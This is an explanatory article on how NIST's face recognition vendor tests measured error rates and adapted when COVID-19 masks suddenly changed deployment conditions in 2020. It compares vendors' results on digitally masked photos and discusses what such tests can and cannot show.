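# How government testing programs keep evaluations valid when deployment conditions shift suddenly

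## The face recognition test, its measures and the change of 2020

The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) is a US government test of software that compares photographs of faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce, began it in 2000. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on large collections of photographs that the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. Agencies and companies that buy face recognition use these rates to choose a product and decide how to set it up.

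Within weeks in the spring of 2020, people in much of the world began covering their noses and mouths against COVID-19. Software that buyers had chosen based on NIST scores now had to match masked faces, which NIST had not yet reported on. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) knew of no large, independent, public test of how masks affect face recognition when they wrote *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, NIST's first report on masks. In April 2020 a buyer could look up, to four decimal places, how often a product failed on visa photographs, but could not look up any error rate for people wearing masks.

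People come to trust a standing test because it repeats the same measurement for years, but the conditions that the measurement describes can change in a month. Any testing program can face this problem, and government institutes that test general-purpose AI models now face a version of it.

### Who submits and who relies on the scores

Most entrants are corporate research laboratories and a few are universities, according to *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (Romine, 2020), testimony that the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory gave to a House committee in February 2020. Any organization in the world may enter for free. Under the plan for the one-to-one test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017), developers submit compiled software without its source code and may enter prototypes, so a version that scores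 well is not always for sale. NIST treats each entry as a black box. It does not train the software or allow it to learn from the test photographs.

NIST does not approve products. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who runs the test, lists certification and procurement as things the benchmarks are not. Buyers still rely on the scores. Identity Week reported that John Wagner, an official of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), testified at the February 2020 hearing that his agency used an algorithm from one of the highest-performing vendors in a NIST report. Romine told the committee that NIST also advised CBP directly on the choice of algorithm, the best settings, and the makeup of the photo galleries that CBP searches. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, Brian Martin of the vendor IDEMIA described FRVT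 as the only independent testing of these commercial products. Martin's company enters the test, so he is not a neutral witness, but his remark suggests that buyers had few alternatives.

For most of its history, FRVT ran only occasionally. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the agency's history of the program, lists editions in 2000, 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. That pace suited a field that changed slowly, but progress then sped up. The 2013 edition drew 16 organizations, while the 2018 test of database searching drew 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university. Romine reported accuracy gains since 2013 far larger than those between 2010 and 2013, because developers had rebuilt their products around deep neural networks. A score could be out of date before the next edition. Companies asked for more frequent testing, and in 2017 NIST told them they could submit one-to-one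 software at any time. The search track took longer to change. NIST ran it in phases during 2018, and NIST (2019) promised continuous updates from that autumn.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), the early report of the new regime, NIST promised updates for new algorithms, datasets and analyses. Accepting software at any time keeps a test up to date with developers' work, but new photographs are needed to keep it up to date with the conditions in which people use the software. In 2019 NIST replaced its mugshot collection with one that had more reliable identity labels and a 17-year span, and it added a comparison of visa-style portraits with border webcam pictures, according to the change log in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*. NIST chose the timing of these changes itself, which it could not do when the pandemic came in 2020.

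The program is still running. NIST renamed it in July 2023, according to the developer Neurotechnology, and split it in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identifying who is in a picture. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers analyzing the picture itself, such as judging how old the person looks or whether somebody has blended two faces into one. In March 2026 the one-to-one results included more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported a further edition that September. In October, Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reported that newcomers to the search track must meet a minimum one-to-one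 accuracy. Testing has not been fully continuous, since NIST put its face and iris tests on hold in 2025 while it upgraded its computers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

### What the software does and how NIST scores it

Face recognition software does either one-to-one or one-to-many matching. One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a border camera compares a traveler with a passport picture. One-to-many matching searches a database for the person in a photograph, as when police look for an unknown suspect among mugshots. The stored photograph is the reference image, and the new one is the probe image.

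The software finds the face in each of two images, turns each face into a list of numbers (a template), and compares the templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software reports a match. The system's owner chooses the threshold and, according to Grother, puts a policy into effect by doing so, with a stricter policy requiring a higher threshold.

Two things can go wrong, and each has its own rate. For a threshold T:

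FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons that score below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

FMR(T) = different-person comparisons that score T or above ÷ all different-person comparisons

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine people the software wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold T lowers FMR and raises FNMR.

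On unmasked border photographs, the best algorithms that Ngan and colleagues tested had an FNMR of 0.003 at an FMR of 0.00001. If 10,000 travelers present their own passports, the software will wrongly reject 10,000 × 0.003 = 30 of them, and an officer will have to check those 30 by hand. If people try to travel on somebody else's passport, the software will let through one attempt in 100,000, on average. A software test cannot measure what share of travelers are impostors. This FMR also doesn't apply to impostors who look for a lookalike's passport, because in most of its photo collections NIST pairs strangers without regard to age or sex, a procedure that Grother and colleagues call "zero-effort".

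At a given FMR, the risk of a false match in a search grows with the size of the gallery. If a search were a series of independent one-to-one comparisons, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N strangers would be 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. At an FMR of 0.00001, that chance is about 0.3% for the 300 passengers of one flight. For a gallery of 12 million people, the size of the mugshot collection in NIST's 2018 search test, the same setting would produce around 120 false matches per search. Search systems therefore need far stricter thresholds or a human to review the candidates, and NIST reports separate error rates for searches. Most of the early mask evidence concerns one-to-one matching, where the arithmetic is simpler.

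NIST has to report FNMR at a fixed FMR partly because every developer invents its own scale for similarity. A buyer can't interpret a raw score without knowing how often comparisons between strangers reach it. Grother ran several algorithms on a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia returned 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since strangers reach such scores in fewer than one comparison in two million. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent returned 2521, which was a failure because nearly half of all comparisons between strangers score at least that high on its scale.

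The other reason is that a developer could make FNMR as small as it liked by lowering the threshold. In the March 2020 tables in Grother and colleagues, one algorithm from the developer VisionLabs wrongly rejected 7 in 10,000 genuine pairs of visa photographs when NIST allowed one false match in 10,000, and 36 when NIST allowed only one in a million. One from Trueface.ai wrongly rejected 69 at the looser setting and 4,321 at the stricter one. Quoting only the 69 would be accurate, but a border agency that bought the algorithm on that basis and ran it at the stricter setting would reject far more genuine travellers than it expected.

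NIST sets the threshold from a target FMR. For a target of 0.00001, it collects the scores that an algorithm gives to pairs of images of different people and uses the score that only the top 1 in 100,000 of those pairs reach. It then counts the pairs of images of the same person that score below this threshold. If the software fails to find a face in an image, NIST gives any comparison involving that image a low score, which raises FNMR and lowers FMR. This matters for covered faces because a mask can prevent the software from finding a face as well as from recognizing it.

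Which error is worse depends on the use. Grother told Route Fifty that when a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner tries again and is mildly annoyed, whereas a phone that opens for a stranger is insecure. In a search for a dangerous person, a false match can mean a false accusation, and a missed match means the system has failed to identify that person.

### What changed in 2020

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions a system meets in use and those it was built for or tested on. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports a conclusion about performance in use, so it is a property of the conclusion rather than of the result. For example, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.003 on border photographs from 2018 remains a correct measurement after a shift, but it may poorly predict how the system will perform at the border from then on.

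Even before the pandemic, a NIST score applied to only one kind of photograph. In the March 2020 tables, an algorithm from the developer Yitu ranked 1st of more than 200 on visa photographs, 34th on mugshots and 77th on "wild" pictures, which included many news-style photographs of people who were not posing. Buyers should therefore have used the column closest to their own purpose, such as visa photographs for checking passports or wild pictures for searching press photographs.

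NIST had no column for masks in that edition. Its six kinds of image were visa photographs, immigration application portraits, border webcam pictures, mugshots, wild pictures, and images from child exploitation investigations. Grother and colleagues mention covered faces only in describing the last two, where the coverings are hair, hands or other objects, and they don't mention masks. The same edition, dated March 25, announced that NIST had closed all four tracks to new submissions because of the virus. Earlier research on covered faces also offered little help. According to Ngan and colleagues, it had dealt with situations such as crime scenes, where people hide their faces on purpose and the pictures are poor for other reasons too. It had not dealt with cooperative travelers who look straight into a decent camera with half their face showing.

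Grother describes face recognition as working within a "capture envelope", a set of limits on pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, covering of the face and other factors. One of his slides gives example pose limits of 8 degrees for tilting the head and 5 degrees for turning or nodding it. Within the envelope, a recent leading algorithm will nearly always find the right person if the stored photograph is not too old, but its accuracy outside the envelope is unknown until someone measures it. A mask moves an otherwise perfect portrait outside the envelope because it hides the nose and mouth, which carry identity information. NIST announced in July 2020 that, in its first measurements on masked faces, even the best algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%.

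Unfamiliar pictures can make the software match strangers more often, as well as reject more people. The owner of a system normally leaves the threshold unchanged, but the false match rate (FMR) promised at that threshold was measured on the old photographs and may not hold for new ones. Grother's slides show that both error rates rise as heads turn further from the camera, and that very small, low-resolution images can produce high scores between strangers. Ngan and colleagues therefore kept each algorithm's threshold at the value that gave an FMR of 0.00001 on uncovered faces and measured both rates again with masks on. Keeping the threshold fixed, rather than resetting it to restore the old FMR, is the right choice for this question because it reproduces what happens at a checkpoint on the day the masks arrive.

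A second kind of change, easily confused with a change in inputs, is a change in what users need the system to do. NIST's offline simulation of face recognition at aircraft boarding is a clear example. The images were real entry and exit pictures, but the task was new. As NIST described it, a match would let a passenger board without showing a boarding pass and would also record that the passenger had left the country. Old scores on similar photographs could be sound without measuring what the airline cares about, which is how many passengers get stuck at the gate with a plane waiting.

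A change in inputs requires new photographs, but the test can keep its old measures. A change in needs may require a new measure or a new simulated task, though the old photographs may still be adequate.

Masks mainly changed the inputs, but operators' decisions mattered too, because software had to process masked faces only where someone had decided that people should keep their masks on. Ngan and colleagues expected demand for recognition with masks on, for instance in immigration settings. They also tested a mask position below the nose, for places where an operator could reasonably ask people to pull the mask down briefly. An operator who had people remove their masks entirely would have faced almost no distribution shift, but longer queues and a higher risk of infection. Changing how a checkpoint is run can therefore be part of the response to a sudden shift, though test scores don't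 measure that option.

### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Biometrics researchers sort tests into three kinds by how much of the real setting they include, and the evidence on masks comes from all three.

A technology test runs software on stored data. NIST can run 200 algorithms on a fixed set of photographs and run another on the same set two years later, so any difference in the scores comes from the software. The continuous FRVT and its successors are technology tests. These tests can also be enormous, which makes it possible to measure tiny error rates. Because the pictures already exist when the test begins, it does not measure how well a camera handles a dark mask or what happens when people get impatient and look away.

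A scenario test evaluates whole systems, cameras included, by sending volunteers through a mock setting such as a pretend boarding gate. The tester fixes the setting, the task and the group of volunteers, and knows who every volunteer is. Such tests include cameras and people but are small, so they provide a good deal of information about false rejections but much less about rare false matches. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if a test produces no false matches in N independent comparisons, one can conclude only that the rate is below about 3/N. Showing an FMR under 0.00001 would therefore take about 300,000 comparisons without an error. Comparing each of 500 volunteers with all the others yields fewer than 125,000 comparisons, and those are not independent because every face recurs.

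An operational test measures a system in real use. The installed system, including its camera, software and threshold, stays fixed while the travelers, light and weather vary as they normally would. Buyers care about these conditions, but the tester often does not know the travelers' true identities. Wagner told the February 2020 hearing that CBP's system had processed 42.7 million people and caught 252 impostors, and that he was not aware of any false positives, according to SC Magazine. Nobody can calculate a false match rate from those figures, because they include only the impostors the system caught, and any it accepted would have passed through without a recorded error.

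FRVT once covered more of this range. According to NIST's history, its first edition paired a technology test with a product usability test, which looked at how well systems controlled access to a place. The continuous test NIST had in March 2020 did not include the usability part, and this affected what the agency could do quickly. Masks appear in an operational test without any action by the tester, and in a scenario test once the tester hands them out, but a technology test includes them only if someone adds masked photographs to the collection. Ngan and colleagues, short of time and resources, had not collected any, so they used software to draw masks onto photographs.

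NIST wrote that published test data can inform the owners of a system, but that it will usually be worth measuring their own algorithm on their own images of people in actual masks. This amounts to advising buyers to run an operational test, which means doing much of the work they had turned to NIST for.

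## Old algorithms tested on digitally masked photos

In a study NIST published in July 2020, Ngan and colleagues digitally drew masks on millions of stored photographs and ran 89 one-to-one algorithms on them. Developers had submitted all 89 between April 2019 and mid-March 2020, without expecting NIST to test them on covered faces. The study therefore addressed only what would happen to an agency's error rates if it already owned one of these products and travelers put on masks.

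Before the study began, NIST told developers that it planned to test their existing algorithms on digitally masked photos, and invited them to submit versions designed to handle masks for the next round. The notice could not affect this round because NIST already had the software. The two algorithms that performed best on the masked photos, from the Chinese developer Deepglint and the American developer Paravision, reached NIST in November and December 2019, too early to have been updated for the pandemic.

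### The photographs

Each comparison simulated an identity check of a traveler at a US border. The reference image was a portrait from an application for immigration benefits, which officials take during an interview with proper lighting and a white background. The probe image was a webcam picture from a border crossing, where an attendant has little time to photograph a cooperative traveler. In these pictures, heads tilt, bright backgrounds leave faces dark, and the eyes are on average only 38 pixels apart. NIST added digital masks only to the border pictures, because a passport or visa photograph from before the pandemic would show the whole face.

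The collection held 1,019,232 application portraits and 5,225,633 border pictures. Ngan and colleagues described these 6.2 million images as showing 1 million people, but that is the number of people in the application portraits. The second mask report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), lists about 2.5 million people in the border pictures. It also lists 3.2 million comparisons between images of the same person and 200 million between images of different people, and these counts matter more for the error rates. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00001, 200 million comparisons produce about 2,000 false matches, enough to tell whether masks double or halve the rate.

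### How NIST drew the masks

To draw a mask on a photograph of an uncovered face, NIST's program first used the open-source toolkit Dlib to find the face and estimate the positions of 68 landmarks on it, such as points along the jaw and nose. For a wide mask, the program joined some of these landmarks into a polygon, adding two points between each pair of neighbors to smooth the outline. For a round mask, similar in shape to an N95 respirator, it drew an ellipse from the landmarks. It then filled either shape with one solid color.

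Ngan and colleagues varied three properties of the mask:

- **Shape:** wide masks stretched across the full width of the face, and round ones covered less of the cheeks.
- **Nose coverage:** a low mask left the nose bare, a medium mask covered it to a typical height, and a high mask reached nearly to the eyes. The largest mask hid around 70% of the face.
- **Color:** masks were either black or a light blue close to that of surgical masks.

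The main results cover nine combinations of mask shape, height and color: wide masks at three heights in two colors, and round masks at three heights in light blue. NIST did not have the time or computing resources to run every algorithm on every combination. It tested all 89 algorithms on the wide, light-blue mask at medium height, but only 21 on the high version.

When Dlib could not find a face in a picture, NIST placed the mask by the position of the eyes, using the proportions of a standard frontal portrait. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a set of slides for a conference that October, explains that the eye positions came from good face recognition algorithms in FRVT itself. Pictures in which Dlib finds no face are probably hard for other software too, so discarding them would have made the test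 too easy and inflated every algorithm's results.

### How many travelers the software rejected

The table shows how many genuine travelers out of 10,000 each of six algorithms would wrongly reject, based on its false non-match rate (FNMR) at the threshold NIST had set using uncovered faces. All the masks are wide and light blue.

| Developer of the algorithm | No mask | Low mask | Medium mask | High mask |
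|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 39 | 77 | 237 | 455 |
| Paravision | 88 | 124 | 281 | 476 |
| NtechLab | 33 | 179 | 642 | 1,126 |
| Dahua | 38 | 328 | 1,784 | 2,026 |
| Neurotechnology | 100 | 794 | 3,450 | 4,460 |
| Idemia | 111 | 2,051 | 6,469 | 6,968 |

Ngan and colleagues wrote that the most accurate algorithms fail on about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, but no single product had both error rates. The 0.3% figure comes from algorithms such as NtechLab's, which was the most accurate on uncovered faces but rejected 11% of travelers in the high mask. Deepglint and Paravision had the 5% rate with masks, and their rates without masks were 0.4% and 0.9%. An agency that had bought the leading product of early 2020 would therefore have seen more failures than the summary suggests.

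For a buyer, the most useful results are the differences between products. Deepglint and Dahua were nearly tied on uncovered faces, with 39 and 38 rejections. With a typical medium mask added to the photos, Dahua's algorithm rejected more than seven times as many people as Deepglint's, a gap that a buyer could not have predicted from their scores on uncovered faces.

The old ranking still had some value, however. Of the eight algorithms with the fewest rejections in the medium mask, seven had also been among the nine best without masks. The exception was Paravision, which rose from 31st place to 2nd. A buyer who had picked from the top of the old list would probably have got one of the better products for masked faces, though Dahua's fall from 4th place to 18th shows the risk.

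Algorithms further down the list lost a lot of accuracy. According to the published tables, 38 of the 89 algorithms rejected fewer than 1% of uncovered travelers, which was competitive at the time. Half of those 38 rejected between 21% and 50% of travelers in the medium mask. At a border post that handles 10,000 people, officers using one of these algorithms would go from checking fewer than 100 people by hand to checking between 2,100 and 5,000 once travelers wore these masks.

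A second attempt might not shorten that queue much. A traveler the software rejects can usually try again with a straighter head or in better light. Ngan and colleagues warned that this may not help when the algorithm systematically fails on masks, because the traveler is still wearing one.

For the median algorithm, they reported that FNMR rose by a factor of around 10 with low masks, 25 with medium masks and 36 with high masks. A product that wrongly rejects 100 of 10,000 unmasked travelers would therefore reject about 1,000, 2,500 and 3,600 with these masks. The factors are rough, and a chart in the same report puts the median increase for the medium mask at 27.9. They also come from different groups of algorithms, and the 21 tested with the high light-blue mask were mostly accurate ones. For those 21, the tables give a median increase of about 20 times for the medium mask and 34 times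 for the high one, so covering the last part of the nose increased errors more than comparing 25 with 36 suggests.

Buyers should also be careful when comparing algorithms by how many times their errors multiplied. With the medium mask, Paravision's errors grew about threefold and Deepglint's grew sixfold, yet Deepglint still rejected fewer people. Paravision's multiple is smaller because it made more errors to begin with.

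Asking people to pull the mask below the nose for a moment would have prevented many rejections. Switching from the medium mask to the low one, which leaves the nose uncovered, cut rejections from 1,784 to 328 for Dahua's algorithm and from 6,469 to 2,051 for Idemia's. Among the algorithms that NIST ran on both the high and low masks, the high mask typically caused 5.7 times as many rejections.

### Shape, color and faces the software could not process

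Wide masks, which hide more of the face, caused more rejections than round ones, by a median factor of 1.7 across the 22 algorithms that NIST tested with both shapes at medium height. Deepglint's algorithm, for example, rejected 237 travelers in 10,000 with the wide mask and 141 with the round one.

Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones. Neurotechnology's rejections, for example, rose from 3,450 to 4,893, but Dahua's fell from 1,784 to 1,186. Ngan and colleagues did not know why color mattered and left the question to the developers.

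Failures to produce a template from a picture may partly explain Dahua's results. These failures occur when the software finds no face or doesn't use the one it found. NIST measured how often this happened on 10,000 pictures for each kind of mask. Dahua's algorithm produced no template for 12.6% of pictures with the medium light-blue mask, but only 5.7% of those with the black one. The gap is about the same size as the gap in its rejections, so color seems to have affected whether this algorithm could process a face at all.

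Two products could therefore fail for different reasons. Samsung S1's algorithm rejected 2.77% of travelers without masks and 94.59% with the medium mask, and it produced no template for 93% of the masked pictures. Idemia's algorithm produced a template for more than 99% of them and still rejected 65% of travelers. Samsung S1's developers had to get their software to accept masked faces, while Idemia's had to make better use of the visible part of the face. A low rate of template failures does not prove that the software found the face, because, as Ngan and colleagues pointed out, it may have made a template from something else in the picture.

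### False matches

In most cases, masks lowered the false match rate (FMR), the share of impostors the software accepts, usually by less than half. If an algorithm accepted one impostor in 100,000 before, it would typically accept between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 once travelers wore masks. Part of this drop may come from NIST's scoring rule, which counts a failure to process a masked impostor's face as a correct rejection.

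Ngan and colleagues concluded that masks did not reduce security by causing more false matches, which was true for the comparison they had tested, between a masked traveler and an uncovered portrait. But in their second report, they found that masks in both photographs raised the false match rate by 10 to 100 times for most algorithms.

### The press release and the 5% to 50% range

In NIST's tables, the best algorithm failed on 2.4% of travelers in the medium mask and on about 5% in the largest one, and none of the leading products came near 50%. Yet NIST's press release of July 27, 2020 opened with a range of 5% to 50% for even the best algorithms. Further down, NIST correctly gave error rates of about 5% for the top algorithms and 20% to 50% for many others that were competitive on uncovered faces. NIST seems to have merged these two findings in the opening sentence.

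With the medium mask, failure rates across all 89 algorithms ran from 2.4% to 100%, so the 5% to 50% range does not describe all of them. Thirty-six algorithms rejected more than half of all genuine travelers, and eight of those had done the same without masks.

Others repeated the faulty range anyway. *NIST Study Finds Masks Undermine Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had called for a moratorium on face recognition, gave it as the result for the 89 algorithms. The trade press repeated it too. Biometric Update's *Paravision biometrics take runner-up in NIST masked faces test* reports that the best algorithms failed 5% to 50% of the time, though it also gives the runner-up's failure rate as 2.81%. It gives the FMR as 0.0001% when NIST had used 0.001%, which makes the test sound ten times stricter than it was.

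Other accounts of the report were more accurate. Fox News (2020) gave failure rates of around 5% for the best algorithms and up to 50% for other competent ones. *Face Recognition and Face Masks* (World Privacy Forum, 2020) took its figures from the report itself, and noted that some algorithms with failure rates of 30% to 50% on masked faces had rates below 1% on uncovered ones.

Changing from Idemia's algorithm to Deepglint's would have cut rejections of photos with the medium mask from 6,469 to 237 in 10,000. A buyer who believed the mistaken claim that even the best software failed up to half the time would have concluded that face recognition was useless on masked travelers and that changing products would not help.

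### What drawn masks made possible

Drawing masks by computer was fast because NIST did not have to recruit or photograph anyone. It also kept the usual strengths of a technology test, since NIST could run every algorithm on the same millions of pictures.

Perhaps the greatest benefit of adding masks digitally was that NIST could compare each border picture with a copy that was identical except for the mask. If Deepglint's algorithm rejected 39 travelers on the originals and 237 on the masked copies, the mask caused the difference. New photographs of people in real masks would also have differed from the old ones in lighting, camera, and time since the application portrait, any of which can change the error rate.

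The same control let NIST separate the effects of height, shape and color. Travelers at a real checkpoint choose their own masks, so a higher failure rate among people in black masks could come from the color, the shape of those masks, or the kind of people who buy them.

Ngan and colleagues also published the exact landmarks used to draw each mask. Other researchers could then repeat the method, but developers could also train their software on masks drawn the same way.

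### What drawn masks left out

NIST's program drew each mask to fit the face beneath it, but real masks come in a few sizes and fit some people badly. The drawn masks were also a single flat color. Many people in 2020 wore masks with patterns, text or company logos, and Ngan and colleagues thought patterns might make it harder for software to locate the face.

The test also left out cameras, as any technology test does. Many cameras adjust their exposure to the scene. A dark mask reflects little light, so the camera may brighten the picture and wash out the skin around the eyes, which the software now depends on. A white mask may have the opposite effect. Some cameras also detect a face before they focus, and may fail to detect a masked one. NIST's pictures could not show these effects because the masks were drawn on photos of bare faces taken years earlier.

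All this suggests that real masks would cause more errors than drawn ones, but there is also an argument for the opposite. Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024) noted in *Face masks and fake masks* that a real mask follows the contours of the face and may preserve some information about its shape, which a flat patch of color covers up. But they also noted that the texture of real fabric might make recognition harder.

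A small German experiment suggests that drawn masks are too easy. *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (Fu, Kirchbuchner and Damer, 2021) examined pictures of 48 people with no mask, with real masks, and with masks drawn by NIST's method. It compared equal error rates, the error rates at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Two algorithms made no errors on uncovered faces. Their equal error rates were 1.2% and 0.6% on drawn masks, and 2.8% and 1.0% on real masks. *Masked Face Recognition* (2021) reports the same pattern for most of the software it covers and for human experts, but it uses the same photographs, so it adds little independent support. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the sample had only 48 people, who took the pictures at home. Even so, it would be risky to treat NIST's figure of 237 rejections in 10,000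 as more than an optimistic estimate for real masks.

NIST also put off some questions it could have studied with drawn masks. It did not break the results down by demographic group, choosing to wait until developers had submitted software that handled masks better. This omission was significant because, as EPIC pointed out, NIST had found only months earlier that false matches could be up to 100 times more likely for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The overall FMR could fall slightly even if it rose for one of these groups.

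The study did not cover one-to-many searches either. Ngan and colleagues argued that the one-to-one results gave a first indication of how those searches would perform, since both kinds of software rely on extracting similar features from a face. That is reasonable for missed matches, but the one-to-one results do not show how often police would get the wrong person when searching a gallery of millions with a masked suspect's picture.

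## New submissions compared with old ones

The first mask study covered software that developers had finished before the pandemic, so it did not show whether newer products handled masks better. In November 2020, Ngan and colleagues published results for 65 one-to-one algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March, alongside the older algorithms still in the test, for a total of 152. NIST used the same 6.2 million photographs of travelers, drew the masks by the same method, and again set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00001 on uncovered faces. Any difference in scores between a developer's old and new algorithms therefore came from the software.

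### Changes to the test

Developers in this round knew that NIST would run their software on masked faces. NIST also ran every new algorithm on unmasked faces, because real systems receive both. Stored photographs from databases and identity cards usually show the whole face, while new ones may show a mask. Without the unmasked test, a developer could have entered a product that worked well on masked faces but badly on unmasked ones, leaving the buyer to work out when to use it. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* reports that some developers handled both kinds of picture in one product, with software that detects whether a face is masked.

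Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors for people wearing masks* reported that NIST raised the time limit for extracting features from an image from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, so that algorithms could handle both masked and unmasked faces. The change was reasonable, but it made new software slightly harder to compare with old. A developer could use the extra half second to run a larger neural network, which might improve accuracy on all photographs, masked or not. Some of the improvement in the new scores may therefore come from algorithms taking longer to run.

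NIST also added red and white masks to the light-blue and black ones. Many algorithms made more errors on red and black masks than on the lighter colors, and for some the gap was large. The new algorithm from Pensees rejected 461 of 10,000 genuine travelers in light-blue masks and 1,338 in red ones. Between Cyberlink's old and new versions, rejections fell from 2,115 to 1,374 with light-blue masks but rose from 2,591 to 4,285 with red ones. A test that used only light-blue masks would have shown only the improvement. Training mostly on pictures of surgical masks might explain these results, but NIST did not investigate the cause.

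The last change was to put masks on the stored photographs as well as the new ones, which exposed a security problem that the first study could not have found.

### How far error rates fell

Ngan and colleagues reported that the median false non-match rate (FNMR) on masked faces was about 25% lower for the new algorithms than for the old ones. That figure seems to describe a drop in how many times errors multiply when a mask goes on, not a drop in the masked error rate itself. The median pre-pandemic algorithm rejected 27.7 times as many travelers with a medium, light-blue mask as without one. For the new algorithms, the median multiple was 20.6, which is about 26% lower.

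A multiple can fall because a product has become worse on unmasked faces. Momentum Digital's old algorithm rejected 66 of 10,000 travelers without masks and 2,685 with masks, a multiple of 41. Its new algorithm rejected 179 and 5,774, a multiple of 32. The new algorithm rejected more than twice as many travelers in both conditions, yet it counts as an improvement by this measure.

In NIST's tables, the median algorithm submitted before mid-March 2020 rejected about 40% of travelers in the medium mask, and the median newer one rejected about 28%. Even 28% is far too many for a border checkpoint, so buyers could not assume that a product was fit for masked travelers because it was new.

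Some developers did much better than the median. Idemia's rejections with the medium mask fell from 6,469 in 10,000 to 539, Fujitsu's from 5,052 to 427 and Tevian's from 5,044 to 547, reductions by a factor of 9 to 12. An agency that already used Idemia's software could have avoided most of its mask-related rejections by installing the next version.

The lowest error rate did not change, however. Ngan and colleagues put the best error rates at 2.4% to 5% with masks, against 0.3% to 0.5% without. The 2.4% belongs to the old Deepglint algorithm that had led the first study. Paravision's old algorithm was still second, just ahead of the best new entry, from Xforward AI, which rejected 2.89% of travelers. But more algorithms now performed well. Six of the new ones rejected fewer than 5% of travelers in the medium mask, compared with only two of the older ones. An agency that could not buy from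 Deepglint or Paravision because of price, law or national security now had alternatives.

Other products still performed poorly on masked faces despite excellent scores on unmasked ones. Rank One Computing entered one algorithm in June 2020 and another in November. Both rejected 65 of 10,000 unmasked travelers, but with the medium mask the June version rejected 3,450 and the November version 5,452. A customer who upgraded expecting better performance with masks would have had more masked travelers rejected.

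Progress was also smaller where masks hid more of the face. For the median new algorithm, FNMR rose by factors of about 6, 20 and 30 with low, medium and high masks, compared with 10, 25 and 36 in the first study. The factor fell by 40% for low masks, which leave the nose bare, but by only 17% for high masks. These percentages are rough because the factors come from different sets of algorithms, but the pattern makes sense, since better software can make more use of the visible part of the face and high masks leave little of it visible.

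In slides presented in October 2020, Ngan and colleagues estimated that masks had set face recognition back two to three years. They compared the error rates of current software on masked faces with those of earlier software on uncovered faces. The November report gives a slightly longer setback, comparing current performance on masked faces to the best performance on unmasked faces in mid-2017. This helps buyers judge the size of the problem, since agencies were already using face recognition in 2017 and could remember how well it worked. But the comparison applies to the leading products and covers only the number of errors, not how often a second attempt would succeed.

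### When both photographs show a mask

The first study found that masks slightly lowered the false match rate. That result holds when a photograph of a masked traveler is compared with a stored photograph of an unmasked face, such as a passport photo, but not when the stored photograph also shows a mask. Ngan and colleagues gave the example of an airport that photographs a masked passenger at check-in and compares that picture with later ones taken at security and at the gate.

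When people wore masks in both photographs and the threshold stayed the same, FMR rose to between 10 and 100 times its former level for most algorithms. A threshold that used to accept one impostor in 100,000 would accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The October slides show increases of 30 and 100 times even among the algorithms from Deepglint, Paravision and Xforward AI, which had the fewest false rejections on masked faces.

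The effect grows when software searches a group of people. If the comparisons are independent, the 0.3% chance that a stranger matches at least one of a flight's 300 passengers rises steeply:

| FMR | Chance of at least one false match among 300 passengers |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 (the original setting) | 0.3% |
| 0.0001 (10 times higher) | 3% |
| 0.001 (100 times higher) | 26% |

NIST had not yet tested searches with masks, so these percentages are only an illustration. They show that a system can go from secure to nearly useless as a barrier without anyone changing its settings.

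An operator might also fail to notice the extra impostors. For many algorithms, masking both photographs produced a lower rate of false rejections than masking only the new one, so passengers would get through the gate faster and staff would deal with fewer complaints. Anyone who judged the system by its queues would conclude that storing masked photographs had been a good idea.

A likely explanation for both effects is that the software treats the mask as part of the face. Two pictures with similar masks would then get a higher similarity score, whether they show one person or two, and more pairs would clear the threshold. The loss of information about the nose and mouth cannot fully explain the effects, because masking only one of the two faces usually made false matches rarer. If the software does treat masks as part of the face, the drawn masks may have exaggerated the problem. The October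 charts are for medium, wide, light-blue masks, so both faces in a pair apparently had the same flat patch of color. Real passengers wear different masks, though surgical masks look much alike.

Two products avoided the increase. FMR stayed roughly constant for the new algorithms from Idemia and Pensees, whichever of the photographs showed a mask. NIST cannot see how a developer's software works, but Ngan and colleagues described a design that would have this effect:

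1. The software checks each photograph for a mask.
2. From an unmasked face, it extracts one set of features for the whole face and another for the area around the eyes, and stores both in the template.
3. From a masked face, it extracts only the features around the eyes.
4. It compares whole faces when neither photograph shows a mask, and eye regions in every other case.

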